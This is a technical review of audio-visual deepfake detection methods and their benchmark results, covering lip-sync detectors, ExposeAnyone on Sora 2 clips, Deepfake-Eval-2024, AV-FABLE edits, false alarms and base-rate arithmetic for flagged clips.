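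Wav2Lip (2020) is the best-known early example of a generator trained against a lip-sync detector. The detector, a network much like SyncNet, was first trained on real footage to judge whether five frames of a mouth matched 0.2 seconds of sound, then frozen while the generator trained. For each generated window, it outputs a probability P that lips and sound match, and the generator's loss includes the term −log P, which is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 0.11 when P is 0.9. Freezing matters because a detector that kept training on generated frames could have learned to spot blurry mouths instead of judging timing.

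Wav2Lip's training pushes its clips towards high synchronisation scores. Real clips get a wide range of scores, because people mumble, turn their heads and talk through a smile, and their cameras may record the sound a frame late. This is why the five-frame version of SpeechForensics failed on Wav2Lip fakes, while the full version, which compares speech over the whole clip, caught them.

That protection lasts only as long as developers don't train generators to pass longer comparisons. TalkLip, which redrew the lips in AV-Deepfake1M, already used a lip-reading network to guide its training. LatentSync, a newer tool, trains with a synchronisation network, and SpeechForensics scored 49.3% on LatentSync's BabelFake clips with real speech. The training signal is a plausible cause of that score, but nobody has retrained the same generator without it and compared the results.

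AVH-Align scored 28.5% on TalkingHeadBench, well below the 50% expected by chance. According to *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes*, the mismatch between sound and picture is less noticeable in these fakes, which would explain a score near 50% but not one this low. Liu and colleagues also tested two classifiers that use only the picture, CViT and EfficientViT, which scored 42.1% and 21.7% on the same benchmark. Better lip-sync can't explain those results. The genuine clips may look worse than the fakes, for example because they have gone through more rounds of compression. RealForensics, which also ignores the sound when it classifies a clip, scored 74.3%.

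### Sound and picture from one model

OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 generate the speech and the face together instead of fitting a mouth to an existing recording. Any mismatch between the two depends on how well the generator has learned how mouths move during speech, which it learns from real video, as the detectors do.

In *ExposeAnyone*, Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026) tested detectors on Sora 2 clips of the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. All three had made their likenesses public through Sora 2's Cameo feature, which puts a real person into a generated video. For each person, the researchers cut 12 eight-second clips from four genuine videos. They used other AI models to describe each scene and transcribe the speech, then gave the descriptions and transcripts to Sora 2 to make 12 matching fakes. Because the fakes have similar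 settings and nearly the same words as the real clips, a detector can't tell them apart by subject matter.

The table gives average AUCs for some of the detectors. The older test sets are DF-TIMIT, the DFDC preview, KoDF and IDForge.

| Detector | Evidence | Needs footage of the person | Four older test sets | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | Facial movement, given the sound | Yes | 95.2% | 94.4% |
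| ID-Reveal | Facial movement | Yes | 70.2% | 81.0% |
| B-Free | Single images | No | – | 71.3% |
| EFFORT | Single images | No | 89.7% | 67.8% |
| SpeechForensics | Match between lips and speech | No | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| POI-Forensics | Identity of face and voice | Yes | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| RealForensics | Picture over time | No | 80.2% | 51.9% |
| AltFreezing | Picture over time | No | 90.3% | 27.3% |
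| AVAD | Sequence of delays between sound and picture | No | 60.0% | 8.3% |

With 36 real clips and 36 fakes, an AUC near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The margin is larger still because several clips come from the same video. SpeechForensics' AUC of 61.1% could therefore be due to chance.

AVAD scored 8.3%, far below chance. On Cuban's clips it scored 0%, rating every genuine clip as more suspicious than every fake. AVAD flags unusual sequences of delay between sound and picture, so the delays in Sora 2's clips were apparently closer to those in AVAD's training footage than the delays in the real clips were. Reversing the score would give 91.7%, but a reversed AVAD would fail on the older lip-sync fakes that it now detects. AltFreezing, which does not use the sound, also scored far below chance, so the quality of the genuine clips may again be part of the reason.

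POI-Forensics did no better than chance even though it had genuine footage to compare with. In earlier tests, its strongest evidence of a fake was a voice that belonged to somebody else, but Sora 2 probably imitates the voice as well as the face. ID-Reveal, which ignores the voice and compares the way a face moves, did much better. The way a person moves may be harder for a generator to copy than their appearance or voice, although a test on three people is too small to settle this.

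### How ExposeAnyone uses the sound

ExposeAnyone, the best detector in that table, comes from the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and appeared in the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference. It trains only on real footage and does use the sound, but it doesn't ask whether lips and speech match. It works as follows:

1. Software fits a 3D face model to every frame of a video and records the face's movement as 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. An eight-second clip gives 200 frames of these numbers.
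2. During training, the researchers add random noise to the sequence. A network receives the noisy sequence and the sound, and learns to predict the noise. To do this well, it has to learn which facial movements usually go with which speech.
3. For each person to be protected, the researchers freeze the network and train a small add-on, about half a million numbers, on genuine clips of that person.
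4. To test a clip, they add noise to its movement sequence and predict the noise twice, with the add-on and without it.

The score is the ratio of the two errors:

A = E|ε − ε̂(z, w, c)|² / E|ε − ε̂(z, w)|²

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the prediction, z is the noisy movement sequence, w is the sound and c is the add-on. E is an average over 60 noise strengths with 64 random draws at each. If the error is 0.50 without the add-on and 0.45 with it, the ratio is 0.90, so knowing the person's habits helped predict the movement. If the error with the add-on is instead 0.51, the ratio is 1.02, which suggests that someone or something else produced the movement.

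Dividing one error by the other matters because some clips are harder to predict than others. If the same person shouts and laughs, the errors might be 0.80 and 0.72, but the ratio is still 0.90. Shiohara and colleagues found that neither error alone separated real from fake clips, so a poor fit between the face and the movement expected from the sound, which a synchronisation detector would look for, was not enough to tell them apart.

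They also tested the detector without sound, and its average AUC on the four older test sets fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. Most of the evidence is therefore in the face's movement, and the sound mainly helps the network predict that movement more accurately. They did not report results without sound on Sora 2.

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics reports in *researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos* that the method was trained on more than 450 hours of footage and identified almost 95% of manipulated Sora 2 videos. The training set actually has 200,359 eight-second clips, or 445 hours. The 95% is the AUC of 94.4%, not the share of fakes caught, which depends on a threshold that Shiohara and colleagues did not set for the Sora 2 test. The AUC was 100% for Altman, 98.6% for iJustine and 84.7% for Cuban, for whom the detector correctly ranked 122 of 144 pairs of real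 and fake videos.

The institute's "more than 95 percent" accuracy on established benchmarks is also an average AUC. Shiohara and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold only on KoDF. They set the threshold from the average and standard deviation of eight genuine clips of each person, and accuracy ranged from 86.4% to 90.9%, depending on how many standard deviations they allowed.

It is roughly right to describe earlier detectors as close to guessing. Of the 23 others tested on Sora 2, 12 scored below 50% and nine scored between 52% and 68%. Only ID-Reveal and B-Free scored higher.

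The institute also says about 60 seconds of footage is enough to adapt the detector to a person, but the Sora 2 test used 40 reference clips per person, totaling more than five minutes, and accuracy improved with longer references in the team's other tests. The detector needs about 46 seconds of computing on a high-end graphics processor for each eight-second clip, and its score is slightly unstable when the person is silent. However, severe compression lowered its AUC by only two points, compared with 37 for AltFreezing.

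### Fakes that people sent in for checking

The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 come from unknown tools and have usually passed through several websites, so it tests more than transfer to a new generator. Boldisor and colleagues ran the published detectors from their earlier comparison on its 577 test segments. SpeechForensics scored 75.6%, RealForensics 74.4%, AVAD 64.8%, AuViRe 63.8% and the unofficial version of AVFF 58.1%. Much of SpeechForensics's score comes from its search for a constant lag between sound and picture.

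Linear classifiers were also trained on frozen embeddings, once with Deepfake-Eval-2024 itself and once with each of two older datasets. Comparing results across these training sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar data.

| Embeddings | Trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Trained on AV-Deepfake1M | Trained on FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAVEn, picture | 75.5% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
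| CLIP, picture | 73.9% | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| AV-HuBERT, picture | 72.1% | 67.7% | 63.7% |
| FSFM, picture | 71.7% | 43.5% | 71.8% |
| AV-HuBERT, both streams together | 70.4% | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Wav2Vec2, sound | 58.7% | 58.6% | 62.3% |

CLIP struggles mostly because the fakes are unfamiliar. Its classifier does worse than guessing after training on AV-Deepfake1M, but training on the same kind of data as the test raises its score by 30 points. Training on such data makes no difference for BRAVEn's visual embeddings (75.5% against 76.0%). That training should have helped if the fakes were merely unfamiliar, and Boldisor and colleagues conclude that the test data is also intrinsically harder than the older sets.

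The ceiling may also be due to the small size of Deepfake-Eval-2024, which has only about 2,000 videos and so gives a classifier few examples of each unknown generator. The classifier's simplicity is probably not the cause, since a more powerful classifier on AV-HuBERT's picture embeddings scored 73.8%, hardly better than the linear one. Wrong labels may contribute too, because genuine segments from partly altered videos may have been counted as fake. With only 70 real segments, small gaps between the best detectors mean little.

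Performance on unsorted uploads would probably be even lower than 76%, because Boldisor and colleagues kept only segments of 3 to 60 seconds in which software could track a single speaking face, at least 100 pixels across, in every frame. They also discarded still images and clips with music instead of speech.

### Long videos with short edits

Forgers can also hide a few seconds of generated material in a long genuine video. *AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, October 2026) provides a benchmark for this, with 16,650 edited videos, each paired with its unedited original. The median video lasts 88 seconds, and the median edited share is 9.45%, or about eight seconds.

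The edits go well beyond speech. The source videos mostly show everyday activities, including cooking filmed with a head-mounted camera, where the cook's face is out of view. A language model picks an event in each video, such as a spoken sentence, a sound or an action, and plans a change to it. One of 27 combinations of generator and editing method makes the change, and the result is inserted into the original footage. The unedited version is cropped and encoded the same way, which removes the file-level shortcuts found in older datasets. Classifiers using only file metadata scored at most 54.6%.

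The table compares five detectors trained on AV-FABLE's labelled edits. Huang and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 256 genuine videos so that it would falsely flag about 5% of them, then kept the threshold fixed. "New sources" are talking-head videos and an existing collection of long edited videos.

| Detector | AUC, familiar sources | AUC, new sources | AUC, new generators | False alarms, familiar sources | False alarms, new sources |
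|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFSR | 96.0% | 89.9% | 79.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| UMMAFormer | 89.2% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| DAV-Det | 80.6% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 4.1% | 40.5% |
| AuViRe | 64.9% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| ICS-Sync | 59.6% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

AuViRe and ICS-Sync, the synchronisation detector of Anshul and colleagues, depend most on agreement between audio and video, and they do badly even on familiar sources. An inserted doorbell sound or an altered object may fit the other stream well, and much of the footage has no talking face for them to use.

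NFSR, Huang and colleagues' own detector, looks for edits in the sound and the picture separately, using frozen embeddings from Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that takes sound and video. Asking Qwen3-Omni directly whether a video was edited gave an AUC of 52.3%, close to chance, but linear classifiers on its frozen embeddings separated edited from genuine segments with AUCs of 90.8% for sound and 80.8% for picture.

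Keeping the sound and picture streams separate also helps to identify which one the forger altered, since a mismatch shows only that they disagree. Huang and colleagues tested videos in which only the speech had changed. NFSR's picture detector flagged 2.9% of them, the same share as for their unedited counterparts. A version that exchanged information between sound and picture wrongly flagged the picture in 11.8% to 15.1% of the edited videos, compared with 4.6% of the unedited ones.

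Huang and colleagues' comparison includes no detector trained only on real footage, so it doesn't directly measure how AVAD, SpeechForensics or AVH-Align perform on long videos. Those detectors might still work on edits to speech with a visible speaker, especially with worst-frame pooling, since an eight-second edit is much longer than a changed word, but they would have nothing to compare in the cooking footage.

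### False alarms on genuine footage

A detection threshold can fail when the genuine footage changes. In AV-FABLE, DAV-Det wrongly flagged 4.1% of genuine videos from familiar sources and 40.5% of those from new sources at the same threshold. Ordinary editing can also cause false alarms in detectors that look for mismatches between sound and video, even when the source stays the same, because much genuine footage has sound that doesn't come from the visible mouth.

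| Genuine footage | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Recording or encoding delay | Every frame looks slightly out of step | Searching over constant shifts |
| Dubbed interview | The voice says different words from the lips | Finding the original; a shift search is no use |
| Voice-over or narrator | The visible person may be silent or saying something else | Checking whether the visible person is the speaker |
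| Cutaway to a listener | The voice continues over another person's face | Splitting the video into shots and scoring each one |
| Singing or loud music | Stretched vowels and background sound weaken the match | A threshold set on similar footage |

The choice of pooling rule also matters for clips with cutaways. Suppose a genuine one-minute interview shows the speaker for 40 seconds, with an average similarity of 0.7 between sound and lips, and a nodding interviewer for 20 seconds, with a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.5, above the 0.3 threshold that Liang and colleagues found separates most real clips from fakes. If the interviewer is on screen for 45 seconds, the average drops to 0.25 and the clip looks fake. A worst-frame rule would flag both versions, even though it works best on short edits.

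Software that finds the active speaker can remove many of these cases. Boldisor and colleagues used TalkNet-ASD for this when they prepared Deepfake-Eval-2024. But such programs also compare lip movement with sound to decide who is talking, so they may classify a badly matched fake, such as a cloned voice over unrelated video, as a person who isn't speaking and remove it before the forgery detector scores it. A developer should count how many known fakes this step removes.

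Unusual genuine footage can be identified before a detector goes into use, without any fakes. Liu and colleagues used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between collections of clips as represented by AVH-Align. Singing clips were 3.4 and 4.7 times as far from two collections of talking clips as those two were from each other. A newsroom could compare its own archive with a detector's training footage in the same way. A large distance would be a good reason to set a separate threshold for that kind of footage, though it wouldn't prove that the detector fails.

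### Clips with no visible face or no speech

A synchronisation detector compares a cropped mouth with speech, so it cannot produce a meaningful score for a clip of a burning building or a crowd seen from behind. If the clip shows a silent face, every alignment fits about equally well, and the score depends on whatever else the network responds to. The safest output in both cases is "cannot assess", because users would take a low fakeness score as evidence that the clip is real.

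Partly hidden mouths cause a milder version of the problem. According to Peng and colleagues, the main kinds of fake that their detector, HAVIC, misses include masked faces, faces in profile and forgeries almost indistinguishable from real footage. Published scores tend to leave out the hardest of these clips. Shiohara and colleagues, for example, excluded videos in which their software couldn't track the face well. If 40 of 100 fakes have no trackable speaking face, a detector that catches none of those and 90% of the rest catches 54 of the 100.

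Generated clips without speech need a different kind of evidence. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an event obeys the laws of physics. It estimates quantities such as an object's position and speed and the times of its sounds, picks laws that apply to the scene, and tests whether the measurements satisfy them. In one generated clip, a bouncing ball's rebounds grew from 0.64 to 0.75 metres, and the gaps between its impact sounds lengthened from 533 to 631 milliseconds. Both should shrink, because a ball that nobody touches loses energy. The sound and picture were therefore both wrong, although they seemed to match each other.

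Zheng and colleagues tested PIVOT on clips from two recent generators that produce sound and picture together, Veo 3.1 Fast and Seedance 2.0, paired with genuine clips of similar events. Its accuracy was 72.2% on Veo and 70.3% on Seedance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, reached 57.2% and 54.0%. If half the test clips were fake, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that PIVOT caught about 53% of the Seedance fakes and wrongly flagged about 13% of the real clips, while Gemini caught about 69% and wrongly flagged about 61%. PIVOT is therefore the more useful of the two, but it only suits events whose motion or sound the software can measure.

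### How many flagged clips are fake

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 1 clip in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Out of 10,000 clips, 100 are fake, and it flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged clips, about 15%, are fake. In general, the share is

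π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of fakes among all clips, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Detecting 90% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate is better than most detectors in this section manage. If the scores of real and fake clips follow normal curves of equal width, it corresponds to an AUC of about 98%. Under the same assumption, the best AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, 76%, corresponds to detecting only about 26% of fakes at that false-alarm rate.

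| Share of clips that are fake | Fakes caught | False alarms | Flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| 1% | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 26% | 5% | 84% |

The third row uses roughly the false-alarm rate that DAV-Det reached on new sources. The last two rows are closer to what a fact-checking service sees, since nearly half of the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, which people had flagged or sent in for checking, were fake. For such a service, even a weak detector's alarm is worth following up, though the detector would miss about three in four fakes. On a platform that scans every upload, the same detector would send reviewers about 19 genuine clips for each fake.
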